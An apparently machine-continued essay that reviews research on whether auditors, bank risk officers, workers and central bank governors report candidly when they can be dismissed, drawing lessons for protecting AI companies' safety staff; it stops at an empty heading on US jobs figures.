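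Firms favoured lenient auditors. Auditors who had given good reports more than 80 per cent of the time got the better match in 65 per cent of rounds, while the others got it in 34 to 42 per cent. Yet firms that chose their auditor did not expect more favourable reports than firms in the other two versions. Executives may also fail to notice how much pressure their choices put on testers.

Auditors reported firms as bad 26 per cent of the time, although those hoping to be chosen could have expected to earn more by calling every firm good. Many of them must therefore have put a considerable value on accuracy or on the nonprofit's money. If all the other auditors always pleased the firms, one bad report in the first study would lose an auditor an expected 25 tokens in the next round, because it would turn an even chance of the better match, worth 50 tokens, into no chance. This loss is roughly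 q times L in the simple model of the previous section. A false good report carried only a 5 per cent chance of a 25-token fine, or 1.25 tokens on average.

Pensamiento and Valdés found no significant difference between the two studies in the effect of being chosen, so the data cannot support an estimate of how far smaller penalties reduce leniency.

### Gratitude and sincere belief

Protection from dismissal removes one reason for leniency, but an overseer may still feel grateful to the executive who appointed them. In the first study, when the clues did not strongly favour the firm, auditors in the version with choice were more lenient than other auditors only if a firm had picked them. Auditors whom a firm had rejected were not significantly more lenient. Fear of losing future work should have affected both groups, because firms would see both groups' records in the next round.

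Pensamiento and Valdés attribute the difference to reciprocity, the wish to return a favour. Auditors who said they felt a strong obligation to the firm showed the same pattern. The evidence is only suggestive, because firms tended to reject stricter auditors, so the two groups differed from the start. Some lenient auditors may also have claimed a sense of obligation to explain their leniency. But if reciprocity does cause leniency, for-cause protection would solve only part of the problem as long as executives choose the overseer.

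*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, opens with the case of Phar-Mor, an American discount drugstore chain that filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992. Its former auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had missed manipulations that overstated earnings by $985 million in three years. Duflo and colleagues summarise the article as arguing that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Such an auditor would not be hiding anything, so protection from dismissal would make little difference to what they report.

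The Gujarat results suggest that this is too pessimistic, since the same audit firms reported quite differently under different terms. Pensamiento and Valdés also asked their auditors how likely each firm was to be good. In the first study, auditors whom firms chose and paid put the chance at 63 per cent on average, and so did auditors whom firms neither chose nor paid. The chosen auditors were more lenient mainly when they themselves thought the firm was probably bad, so they had read the clues correctly but reported something else.

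That suggests job protection could help, because an overseer who knows the truth could report it under better terms. But the researchers shuffled the groups every round, so auditors never got to know a firm well. A safety tester may work beside the same engineers for years, so sincere bias has much more time to develop.

### When the report goes to the board

Companies often try to make internal auditors more independent by having them report to the audit committee instead of management. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this practice with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors saw more personal threat in reporting a high risk of fraud to the audit committee than to management, which led them to assess the risk as lower when they were reporting to the committee.

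One explanation is that a report to the committee has larger consequences. A manager can look into a suspicion quietly, while a committee may order an investigation. The investigation then embarrasses either the managers the auditor works with every day or, if it finds nothing, the auditor. Norman and colleagues also thought that the audit committee could threaten an auditor's independence. In the simple model, reporting directly to directors may therefore raise q as well as b.

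Self-protection is the likelier explanation for the lower assessments, because perceived threat played a part in them, but they could also have been the honest ones if auditors exaggerated the risk when reporting to management. Norman and colleagues also tested whether splitting the overall judgement about fraud into separate parts would help, and this did not bring the expected benefits either. More detailed forms may not be enough to make a nervous overseer more candid.

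The experiment gives AI companies reason to doubt that a reporting line to the board is enough protection. If the chief executive can still dismiss the head of safety, using that line means openly challenging the chief executive. The head of safety might be more willing to use it if the directors controlled dismissal, but Norman and colleagues compared different recipients of reports, not different rules on dismissal.

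### Separating removal from everything else

The Gujarat experiment cannot show what would happen if a company adopted for-cause protection and changed nothing else, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central pay and repeat checks together, and later added the bonus. They had too few plants to test each change separately and doubted that some would work alone. An auditor whose work was not checked could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Even with repeat checks, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned.

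Two patterns in their data suggest that the risk of dismissal only partly explained how auditors reported. When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at plants on the new terms rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, although plants on the new terms had already been unable to dismiss their auditors for a year. There was also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants, which could still replace them, after a recent repeat check at another plant they audited. The researchers did not randomise the start of the bonus or auditors' recent experience of checks, so other causes are possible.

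Pensamiento and Valdés came closer to isolating the power of removal, because two versions of their game differed only in the firm's power to choose its auditor. The auditors' source of pay and risk of a fine stayed the same. But that power had two effects, making an auditor both grateful for one job and anxious about the next. A rejected auditor also kept working at a higher cost, which is a much milder penalty than being fired.

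The distinction between choosing and dismissing an inspector matters less for outside evaluators hired for one model at a time, so experiments on selection apply to them fairly directly. For employees, appointment and dismissal are separate decisions, and a company can restrict dismissal without changing how it makes appointments.

An experiment to isolate the effect of the power to dismiss would appoint, pay and check all inspectors in the same way and assign them at random to three groups. The inspected party could dismiss inspectors in the first group after reading their reports, dismiss those in the second only for a listed reason, and never dismiss those in the third. The experimenter would also need to know what problems there were to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution, in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor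 reports it. An AI company could do this by giving its testers a model that it knows has a dangerous ability and counting how many report it to the directors.

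## Company auditors, risk officers and whistleblowers: the statistical evidence

Company records cover overseers who risked their jobs and sometimes lost them. These overseers were not randomly assigned to their employers, so researchers have to separate the effect of removability from the effects of other differences between companies. The best records are on outside auditors who doubt that a client will survive.

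### The going-concern warning

An outside auditor checks a company's yearly accounts and publishes an opinion on them. The accounts normally assume that the company is a "going concern", meaning that it will stay in business. For example, they may list a half-built factory at what it cost, although it would sell for far less in a bankruptcy. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* explains that US auditors must modify their opinion if they have substantial doubt that the company can continue. They look about a year ahead.

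Managers have good reason to fear unfavourable audit opinions. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) reports that these opinions tend to come with falling share prices and make it harder to raise money, and that executives may also lose pay or even their jobs as a result.

Researchers can study this warning more easily than most bad news because an auditor either gives it or doesn't, in a dated public document. They don't have to interpret softened wording, and they can check whether the company then replaced the auditor and whether it went bankrupt.

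Many studies have found that only about half of bankrupt US companies had an auditor's warning in their last accounts. Some of the others failed too suddenly for any auditor to foresee, so suppression does not explain all the missing warnings. Auditors also issue warnings about many companies that survive, so a manager who dismisses an auditor after a warning may believe that the auditor was wrong.

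### Audit committees as protectors

*Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) examined which clients of the six largest audit firms dismissed their auditor after receiving a new going-concern warning between 1988 and 1999. Audit committees protected auditors better when more of their members were independent of management, when members knew more about corporate governance, and when members owned less of the company's stock. The link between independence and protection grew stronger over the period.

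The finding on stock ownership fits Levitt and Snyder's argument about people with a stake in the project. A director who owns many shares loses money when a warning becomes public, and so may be less willing to defend the auditor who gave it.

An earlier study by Carcello and Neal, from 2000, found that auditors of struggling companies gave more warnings when the audit committee was independent. From the two studies, they concluded that when directors with ties to management dominate the committee, managers can often press the auditor for a clean report and dismiss one who refuses.

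Counting dismissals alone would hide much of this. Suppose auditors ought to issue warnings about 100 companies with independent committees and 100 with friendly ones. In the first group they warn about 80 companies and lose 8 of them as clients. In the second they warn about 30 and lose 9. The dismissal counts are almost the same, but the chance of dismissal after a warning is 10 per cent in the first group and 30 per cent in the second, and investors in the second group miss 50 more warnings.

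Companies choose their own committees, which weakens the comparison. Lennox points out that managers who intend to mislead investors have less reason to set up an independent committee. Auditors may therefore be safer at companies with independent committees partly because those companies have more honest managers.

Carcello and Neal also found that independent committee members left at a significantly higher rate after their company dismissed its auditor. Protection that depends on a few directors ends when they leave, and this would also apply to a head of AI safety whose only defenders sit on a board committee.

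### What a company gains by switching

Managers gain little from dismissing an auditor if the next one gives the same warning. Early US research compared the last opinion from the old auditor with the first opinion from the new one, found little improvement, and concluded that "opinion shopping" was futile.

Lennox argued that this was the wrong comparison. Suppose a struggling company has an 80 per cent chance of a warning from its current auditor and a 50 per cent chance from a new one. If 100 such companies switch, about 50 receive a warning, but about 80 would have received one had they all stayed. A researcher who looks only at the opinions issued after the switch may miss this difference and think the switch achieved nothing.

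The better comparison needs an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. In a study of UK companies published in 2000, Lennox used companies' finances, size and previous audit opinions to predict the chance of an unfavourable opinion from the existing auditor and from a new one. Companies dismissed auditors more often when a new auditor looked more lenient.

The later US study, covering 1996 to 1998, included 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 per cent of the dismissals, or about 140. These dismissals also came later in the reporting period than the others. Managers may have waited until they could guess what the auditor would say, wanted to leave the new auditor less time to find problems, or needed longer to find a compliant firm.

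The 17 per cent figure is a statistical estimate of motive, based on a model that cannot include everything managers know. For example, a company whose managers privately know that its prospects are improving might change auditors for another reason and then receive a better opinion that it deserves. The figure also does not measure how many auditors gave way to pressure, since an auditor who gives way usually keeps the client.

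Audit committees apparently recognised that some of these dismissals were opinion shopping. US companies had to disclose whether the committee had approved a change of auditor, and Lennox found approval less likely when the model indicated opinion shopping. A lack of approval can also mean that the committee took no part in the decision, but the result held when Lennox used the number of committee meetings to account for this. Independent members were more likely to leave committees that disapproved, though companies did not disclose whether those members had resigned in protest or lost their seats.

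US companies already had to report changes of auditor, and any recent disagreements with them, to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. Lennox expected this to make opinion shopping rarer than in the UK, because investors react badly to such disagreements. Outsiders have much less information when an AI company moves its head of preparedness without announcing it, as OpenAI did in 2024.

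Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied Lennox's method to a long run of Spanish data and also found successful opinion shopping. Companies gained by switching audit firms, but there was no evidence that they gained by changing the partner in charge of the audit within the same firm.

A more favorable audit opinion after a switch may even be more accurate. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, found that US companies avoided going-concern warnings by moving to a different office of the same audit firm. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* reports that the motive was more to find better information than to hide bad news, because clients tended to move to larger offices with relevant expertise. An AI company could have an equally good reason to replace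 an outside evaluator, but it would be hard to tell from the change alone.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley moved

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Until then, managers often chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and decided when to change firms, even where a committee formally approved the decision.

The Act made each listed company's audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, and for settling the auditor's disagreements with managers. The auditor now reports directly to the committee. Every member must be an independent director and may not take consulting fees from the company. The committee can hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and must give employees a way to raise accounting concerns anonymously.

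The Act left auditors removable but changed who could remove them. Mayhew and Pike studied a similar change in laboratory markets, where auditors violated their independence less often once investors had the power to hire and fire them. The Act did not give the same protection to the head of internal audit, whose position is closer to that of safety staff in an AI company.

Opinion shopping continued under the new rules. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012, which suggests that they could still find an audit firm less likely to raise concerns. The research linked the practice to poorer audits and a greater likelihood of reporting failures. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) notes that opinion shopping can also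 mean keeping an auditor who is open to influence, so it does not always require a dismissal.

The protective effect that Carcello and Neal found is also harder to see in later data. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* found no significant link between committee members' accounting expertise and dismissals after a going-concern warning. Other features of the committee did not predict whether auditors gave the warning. This may be because the Act made committees more alike. If every committee is formally independent, researchers can no longer compare independent committees with the rest, so they may find no differences between companies even if the rule helped them all.

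### Independent directors under a powerful chief executive

Even a committee of independent directors may defer to the chief executive. Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016), in *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, tested this by examining weaknesses in companies' internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Where the chief executive had little power, companies with more financial experts on the audit committee had fewer weaknesses. This benefit shrank as the chief executive's power increased, and it disappeared where chief executives were most powerful.

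Such a committee is legally independent but not very independent in practice. A company may have few known weaknesses because nobody has reported them. Lisic and colleagues therefore offer better evidence about whether committees did their job than about whether individual auditors kept quiet.

Chief executives can also influence who joins the audit committee. Bedford (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, found evidence that powerful chief executives still influence board appointments through informal channels, such as social ties with the directors who nominate new members. At their companies, the more effective accounting experts were less likely to chair the audit committee. There was no sign that these experts had avoided such companies, so their own choices are less likely to explain the pattern.

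This weakens the case for a simple rule that only an AI company's independent directors may dismiss its head of safety. The rule would probably help most where the chief executive has the least influence over the board.

### Risk officers in banks

A bank's chief risk officer estimates how much the bank could lose on its loans and investments. Like an AI safety tester, the officer often has to tell colleagues that something profitable is too dangerous. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 let researchers check which banks had kept their risks under control.

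Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 US banks. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The better returns were mostly smaller losses. More general measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly did not predict better results, and some predicted worse ones.

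Independent directors represent shareholders, who may want a bank to take large risks. Giving a risk officer access to a board of independent directors therefore helps only if the directors want to hear about the dangers. Investors in AI companies may similarly prefer a fast launch.

The banking result seems at odds with Norman and colleagues' experiment, in which internal auditors rated fraud risk lower when they had to report to the audit committee. But Norman and colleagues measured what auditors were willing to report, while Aebi and colleagues measured how much banks' owners lost. A risk officer who reports to the board might have more authority to stop a loan without being any more candid.

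Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength and independence of each bank's risk function. Their index covered the chief risk officer's rank and pay relative to the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk (the size of the loss on a bank's worst days). From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

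Both results could arise because cautious banks choose strong risk officers. Suppose 50 cautious banks lose 2 per cent of their loans and 50 bold ones lose 6 per cent, whatever their risk officers do. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have a strong risk officer, the banks with strong officers lose 2.8 per cent on average and the others lose 5.2 per cent. Strong risk officers would then appear to cut losses almost in half, even though they had no effect.

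Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this in an earlier version of the paper, which used data on the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, by comparing each bank with itself in different years. This removes the effect of any permanent caution at a bank. They also allowed for the possibility that past risk had led a bank to change its controls, and the result held. But a new chief executive might appoint a powerful risk officer and cut back on risky lending at the same time, and this method would still attribute the whole improvement to the officer.

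Neither study tests removability directly. A reporting line does not determine who can dismiss the officer. High pay could mark an officer as important, but it could also make dismissal a stronger threat because the officer has more to lose. These studies give a board reason to want a senior risk officer with direct access to it, but they do not show how much for-cause protection would add.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

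HBOS, a large British bank, came close to collapse in 2008. Paul Moore, its former head of group regulatory risk, told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that he had warned the board the bank was growing too fast and its sales culture was out of control. Moore said that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him in late 2004 for doing his job and had given responsibility for risk to a sales manager who had never managed risk.

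HBOS said that KPMG, an accounting firm, had investigated Moore's allegations at the time and found no merit in them, and that the financial regulator had accepted the bank's changes as appropriate. Crosby also denied the allegations, but resigned as the regulator's deputy chairman the day after Moore's evidence became public. Moore objected that KPMG was not independent, because it was also the bank's paid auditor. His 2005 settlement of a legal claim against HBOS had required him to keep quiet.

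The bank's failure does not show why Crosby dismissed Moore. Moore had worked mainly on whether the bank was treating customers properly and following the regulator's rules, while the largest losses came from lending to companies and property developers. A parliamentary commission did find in 2013 that the bank's successive heads of risk lacked experience in the field and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. They had reason to avoid offending the colleagues they were supposed to check, even if nobody threatened to dismiss them.

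### When losing a job costs less

Studies of auditors and risk officers leave open whether fear of losing a job causes silence. An ideal test would change only the cost of job loss. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) came close by using large increases in US unemployment benefits, which temporarily replace part of the wages people lose with their jobs.

Suppose a factory worker earns $800 a week, expects to need 20 weeks to find another job, and would receive $300 a week in benefits. Dismissal would cost the worker $10,000, which is L in the simple model of reporting. If the state raises the benefit to $400 a week, L falls to $8,000, while the boss has the same power as before and faulty machines are just as dangerous. If more workers then complain about faulty machines, fear of losing pay was probably keeping some of them quiet.

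Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator when benefits rose. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints were not all unfounded. The effects appeared mainly at firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls. This pattern is hard to explain if higher benefits simply made all workers more willing to complain.

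Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to testing job loss as a cause of silence, because state governments changed the benefits, not the companies whose workers complained. The test is still imperfect because states may raise benefits when the economy is changing in ways that also affect workplace safety. Workers dismissed for misconduct may also have no right to benefits, so an employer can take away part of the protection by inventing a misconduct charge.

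The workers who complained were also not overseers. Reporting risks was not their job, and they complained to a regulator outside the company. An AI safety tester may feel a stronger duty to speak but has far more to lose. A few hundred dollars a week in benefits would make little difference to someone giving up $400,000 in pay and shares. The closer equivalent would be a severance payment large enough to matter to that tester.

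Cutting benefits appears to have the opposite effect. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (2021, published in the American Economic Review in March 2026), Dahl and Knepper studied North Carolina, which cut its unemployment insurance by 50 per cent after the recession of the late 2000s. Nobody can count the victims who kept quiet, so Dahl and Knepper looked at how selective workers were in reporting harassment to the federal agency that handles such cases. If fear stops workers from reporting the cases they are less sure of winning, the cases they do report should be stronger on average.

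Suppose workers would normally report 100 cases, of which 20 would succeed. After a cut in benefits, they report only 70, of which 18 succeed. The success rate rises from 20 to about 26 per cent, even though two people with good cases get no remedy. In North Carolina, Dahl and Knepper found that selectivity rose by more than 30 per cent. They also found that it increased when unemployment rose and new jobs became harder to find, especially in industries that employed more men and in workplaces with more male managers.

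This supports the prediction that fear suppresses uncertain findings first. It also gives directors a reason to be cautious when a safety team's warnings nearly always turn out to be right, because the team may be holding back everything it cannot prove, though it may also just be very good at its job.

### Changing the rules on dismissal

In most of the United States, workers dismissed for reporting a danger once could not sue their employers. Federal law has banned retaliation for safety complaints since 1970, but it leaves enforcement to the government and gives workers only 30 days to report retaliation. Starting in the 1970s, many states adopted a "public policy exception" to employment at will, which lets workers sue employers who dismiss them for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury.

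Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, estimated the exception's effect by using differences in when states adopted it. They found that it substantially reduced injuries, and that its spread explains 14 per cent of the decline in the rate of fatal injuries between 1979 and 1994. In the simple model, the exception lowers q, the added chance of dismissal, because an employer who might be sued has more reason not to dismiss someone who complains.

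Fatal injuries are a useful measure because employers can rarely hide them. If the exception had only made people more willing to report minor injuries, recorded injuries would have risen. The study shows that workplaces became safer, but it does not count the warnings that may have contributed. Some employers may have fixed hazards in advance because they expected workers to speak up. Others may have done so because injured workers could now claim compensation without fear, which made injuries more expensive.

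The exception is also weaker than for-cause protection, because the worker still has to show that the employer's real reason was illegal. It reduced injuries anyway, which is encouraging for AI safety staff. However, a factory worker can usually point to a broken guard or a blocked exit. A tester whose evidence is an ambiguous test result would find it harder to convince a court that they were dismissed for giving a warning rather than for poor judgement.

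Workers may also stay silent because they doubt that anyone will act. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, list this doubt alongside fear of retaliation and add that employees often do not know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes. Regulators increasingly respond with press releases that describe how whistleblowers contributed to enforcement. Protection from dismissal neither removes the doubt nor informs employees about the programmes. A tester who cannot be dismissed may still see little point in reporting a danger to directors who ignored the last warning.

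## Central bank governors and official statisticians

Many central bank governors can be removed only for cause, which is stronger protection than the right to sue that many US states gave to workers fired for whistleblowing. The laws protecting governors differ between countries and over time, so economists can compare what happens to governors with more and less protection. Official statisticians are closer to safety testers than governors are, because their whole job is to report what they find, while governors mainly make decisions. However, the evidence about statisticians comes mostly from individual cases.

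### Why governments give up the power to dismiss

A central bank sets short-term interest rates. Cutting them usually speeds up the economy for a while and raises prices later, which tempts a government facing an election. Suppose the government promises 2 per cent inflation. Once firms and unions have set prices and wages on that basis, the government gains by breaking its promise and cutting rates. But firms and unions can anticipate this, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets higher inflation without extra jobs. Economists call this the time inconsistency problem. A government can make its promise more believable by handing the decision to someone who dislikes inflation and whom it cannot easily dismiss.

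*Do Markets Care About Central Bank Governor Changes?* (Moser and Dreher, 2007) sets out a simple model of this arrangement, in which average inflation equals χy* / (1 + γε). Here χ is how much the government cares about output relative to inflation, and y* is how far above its normal level the government would like output to be. The term γ is the governor's independence, which runs from 0 (the government decides everything) to 1 (the governor does), and ε is how much more the governor dislikes inflation than the government does.

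Suppose χ is 1 and y* is 6, so a government that controls interest rates itself produces 6 per cent inflation. A governor with an ε of 2 lowers inflation to 2 per cent with full independence, or to 3 per cent with half as much. A governor with an ε of zero shares the government's aims and produces 6 per cent inflation even with full independence. Protection from dismissal therefore lowers inflation only to the extent that the governor's aims differ from the government's.

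### Counting laws and counting governors

Researchers measure a central bank's legal independence by scoring the law that governs it. A widely used index by the economist Davide Romelli runs from 0 to 1 and covers rules such as how governors are appointed and removed, what goals the bank must pursue, and whether it may lend to the government. The index can mislead because governments do not always follow the law, or can get round it.

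The main alternative is the turnover rate, the average number of changes of governor per year. In Turkey, one governor took office in July 2019. His successor took over in November 2020 and left in March 2021, during a dispute with President Erdoğan over interest rates. That makes three changes in the three calendar years from 2019 to 2021, a turnover rate of 1.0. If every governor served one full five-year term, the rate would be 0.2.

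In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) counted 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks from 2000 to 2024. The average turnover rate was 0.19 changes per bank per year (132 divided by 28 banks times 25 years), or about one change every five years at each bank. They also judged which changes were politically motivated, so a separate turnover rate can be calculated for those.

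| | Banks | Changes of governor | Changes per bank per year | Politically motivated changes per bank per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging markets | 17 | 93 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Advanced economies | 11 | 39 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| All | 28 | 132 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Overall turnover among central bank governors was about one and a half times as high in emerging markets as in advanced economies, but politically motivated turnover was nearly six times as high. The overall rate does not show most of that difference because it counts retirements and sackings the same way.

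A low rate is also hard to interpret, because the government may be unable to dismiss its governor or may not want to dismiss one who does what it wants. Bolhuis and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik, which found that governors affiliated with the party in power lasted longer. Counts of auditor dismissals can mislead for the same reason.

### Does inflation cost governors their jobs?

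Countries that often change central bank governors tend to have high inflation. Governors who fear dismissal may give in to politicians and let prices rise, but governments may also sack governors because prices have already risen.

Dreher, de Haan and Sturm (2007), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, tested this second explanation with data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. Governors were more likely to be replaced when inflation was high. Elections, political instability and the approaching end of a term also raised the chance. After the researchers accounted for inflation's effect on turnover, the link between turnover and inflation across countries was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that turnover was a poor indicator of independence.

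The objection is serious for anyone who wants to learn from dismissals. Suppose 20 countries have 30 per cent inflation for reasons no governor could control, and their frustrated governments replace the governor every two years. Another 20 have 3 per cent inflation and replace the governor every five years. Turnover would perfectly predict inflation, although no dismissal had affected prices. Likewise, an AI company might keep replacing its head of safety because its models keep failing, even though the turnover did not cause the failures.

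In *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, Vuletin and Zhu (2011) separated governors who left before their terms ended from those who left on time, and new governors who came from the executive branch from those who did not. Only early exits and replacement by government allies were associated with higher inflation. This is some evidence against the explanation that governments simply change governors more often in bad times, since routine changes might then be associated with inflation too. But a government worried about rising prices may be especially likely to remove a governor early, so inflation could still be causing the removals.

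Financial markets help narrow down the timing. Investors already know last month's inflation when a government announces a new governor, so a sudden move in market prices that day should mostly reflect the announcement. Moser and Dreher studied such announcements in 20 emerging markets from 1992 to 2006. Currencies fell on the day, mainly when governors were leaving before their terms were due to end. Markets reacted about as badly whether the central bank's legal independence was strong or weak. Investors evidently saw an early exit as bad news about the bank's freedom, even where the law protected it, although they may also have taken a sacking as a sign that the government was in more trouble than they had thought.

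### What follows a political change of governor

Bolhuis and colleagues had to decide which of their 132 changes of governor were political. They first set aside those that followed clear rules, with no press reports that the government disliked the outgoing governor or was doing the incoming one a political favour. For the rest, all three researchers independently read the news coverage to work out the motive. They did not count a departure over a personal scandal as political.

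Some cases required judgement to classify. The researchers coded Raghuram Rajan's 2016 departure from India's central bank as political, even though his three-year term had ended, because earlier governors had received two-year extensions and he had come under public attack in the preceding weeks. They coded Philipp Hildebrand's 2012 resignation from Switzerland's central bank as non-political because it followed a controversy over his wife's currency trading rather than a policy dispute.

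They classed 50 of the 132 changes as political, or 38 per cent. Only 5 of the 50 were in advanced economies, and in four emerging markets at least three-quarters of all changes were political. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. After political changes, 30 per cent of new governors were members of a political party when they took office, compared with 4 per cent after routine changes, and 34 per cent had a PhD, compared with 60 per cent.

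Inflation was higher and more volatile under politically appointed governors, and so were forecasts of inflation up to five years ahead. These differences remained when comparing governors within the same country and allowing for worldwide swings in inflation. Forecasters also seemed less confident that political appointees would bring inflation back down. When annualised inflation came in one percentage point above expectations, inflation forecasts for the coming year rose by 0.79 points under political appointees and 0.36 points under other governors. Forecasters expected political appointees to raise interest rates by only about 0.5 points in response to an extra point of inflation, compared with about 0.73 points for other governors.

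To get closer to cause and effect, Bolhuis and colleagues followed each country for two years after a change was announced and compared it with countries that had no change at the time. They adjusted for recent trends in inflation, growth, interest rates and the exchange rate, since a government might make a change because the economy was already doing badly. After political changes, interest rates fell, inflation and expected inflation rose, and the economy grew faster for a while. Routine changes had no such effect on interest rates. Forecasts of government borrowing hardly changed, so higher public spending is unlikely to explain the growth. The estimates are imprecise and depend heavily on a few countries with many political changes.

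The effect on inflation forecasts depended on who took over. Bolhuis and colleagues classed governors as unorthodox if, for example, they were willing to help finance the government or paid less attention to an inflation target. When a political change brought in an unorthodox governor, forecasts of inflation five years ahead rose about one percentage point more over two years than in comparable countries. When it brought in an orthodox governor, they did not rise noticeably. This fits Moser and Dreher's formula, in which a governor's aims matter as well as their freedom. But the researchers classified governors using press articles from their whole time in office, collected by a language model. A governor who presided over high inflation may have attracted more articles describing their policies as unorthodox, which would exaggerate the difference.

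The study cannot isolate the effect of dismissal either. A change counts as political if the government forced the old governor out or chose the new one for political reasons, so some of the 50 governors may have retired on schedule and been replaced by party loyalists.

Countries with stronger central bank laws did not have a noticeably smaller share of changes of governor that were political. Where most changes were political, forecasts of long-term inflation were about one percentage point above the central bank's target, and where nearly all were, they were more than two points above. The index of legal independence had no such relationship with inflation forecasts. With only 28 central banks, a modest benefit from good laws could easily go unnoticed, and countries with meddling governments may have had more reason to pass strict laws. Still, the laws alone were a poor guide to which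 governors were safe in their jobs.

### Protected posts attract political appointments

A government that cannot dismiss a governor has more reason to care who gets the job. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examined 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, when many countries gave their central banks more independence. If the reforms had worked as intended, governments should have appointed fewer political allies.

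The researchers used three tests to judge the independence of each appointment. They checked whether the new governor had come straight from a government job, had relatives in the ruling party or shared its ideology. They read international press coverage from the time. And they surveyed academic economists in each country, and 262 of 587 replied. Each appointment's score, from 0 to 1, was the share of the three tests that suggested independence.

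Legal reforms did not lead to more independent appointments, even when they specifically dealt with how governments appoint and dismiss governors. Where central banks also gained the power to set monetary policy, stronger protection for governors was associated with markedly more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues call this a "seesaw effect", a term from earlier work by Daron Acemoglu and others, in which politicians who lose one means of control turn to another. The tendency was weaker in countries under outside scrutiny because they were joining the European Union or borrowing from the IMF.

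Some of the evidence is open to question. Shared ideology was by far the most common tie, found in about 45 per cent of appointments, and a governor can agree with a government without taking orders from it. The survey went out in 2020, so some economists were recalling how independent a governor had seemed decades earlier, and they already knew how that governor had gone on to act. However, the results held for each of the three tests separately, and the press reports, unlike the survey answers, were written at the time.

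Governors who looked more independent when appointed also had better records. An increase of one standard deviation in the score, slightly more than passing one extra test, was associated with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower and a 4.1-point lower chance of a government debt crisis during the governor's tenure. The researchers warn that political appointees may not be causing the inflation, because governments may appoint more allies when inflation and debt are already a problem. Investors seemed to think the choice mattered, since government bonds rose slightly in value around the announcement of more independent governors.

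Either an appointee's loyalties or the government can change. Yannis Stournaras moved from finance minister to governor of the Bank of Greece in 2014, which counts as a political tie, yet Ioannidou and colleagues give him as an example of a governor under pressure. Prosecutors brought a case against his wife, which many people saw as an attempt to make him resign. She was eventually found not guilty. Protection from dismissal would not have helped against that kind of pressure.

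The seesaw effect could occur at an AI company that protects its head of safety from dismissal. If the chief executive still makes the appointment, that protection gives the chief executive a stronger reason to choose somebody agreeable, whom the company would then find hard to remove. The problem would be worse if overseers were loyal to whoever picked them out of gratitude, as some of Pensamiento and Valdés's auditors may have been.

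### Policy is not candor

These studies mainly measure policy, through inflation and interest rates, rather than whether a central bank's governor reported honestly on the economy. A governor who sincerely expects inflation to fall may set the same interest rate as one who hides a worrying forecast to please the president. The studies are therefore good evidence that governments evade legal protections, but weaker evidence that officials who lack job security conceal what they know.

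*(Why) Do Central Banks Care about Their Profits?* (Goncharov, Ioannidou and Schmalz, 2023) comes closer to reporting, since it looked at whether central banks announced a profit or a loss each year. A central bank does not exist to make money, so results very close to zero should be small profits about as often as small losses. But small profits were disproportionately common, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors reported suspiciously many readings just under the legal limit.

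The pattern was stronger when political pressure was greater and when the governor was eligible for reappointment. The finding about reappointment is more useful here, because a governor who hopes for another term has something to lose even if the government cannot dismiss them mid-term. But a bank can avoid a small loss by changing its investments as well as by choosing convenient accounting, so the figures may have been accurate. Goncharov and colleagues also found that banks which preferred small profits tended to have lower interest rates and higher inflation, which suggests the wish to avoid reporting a loss may have affected policy too.

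### The American jobs figures

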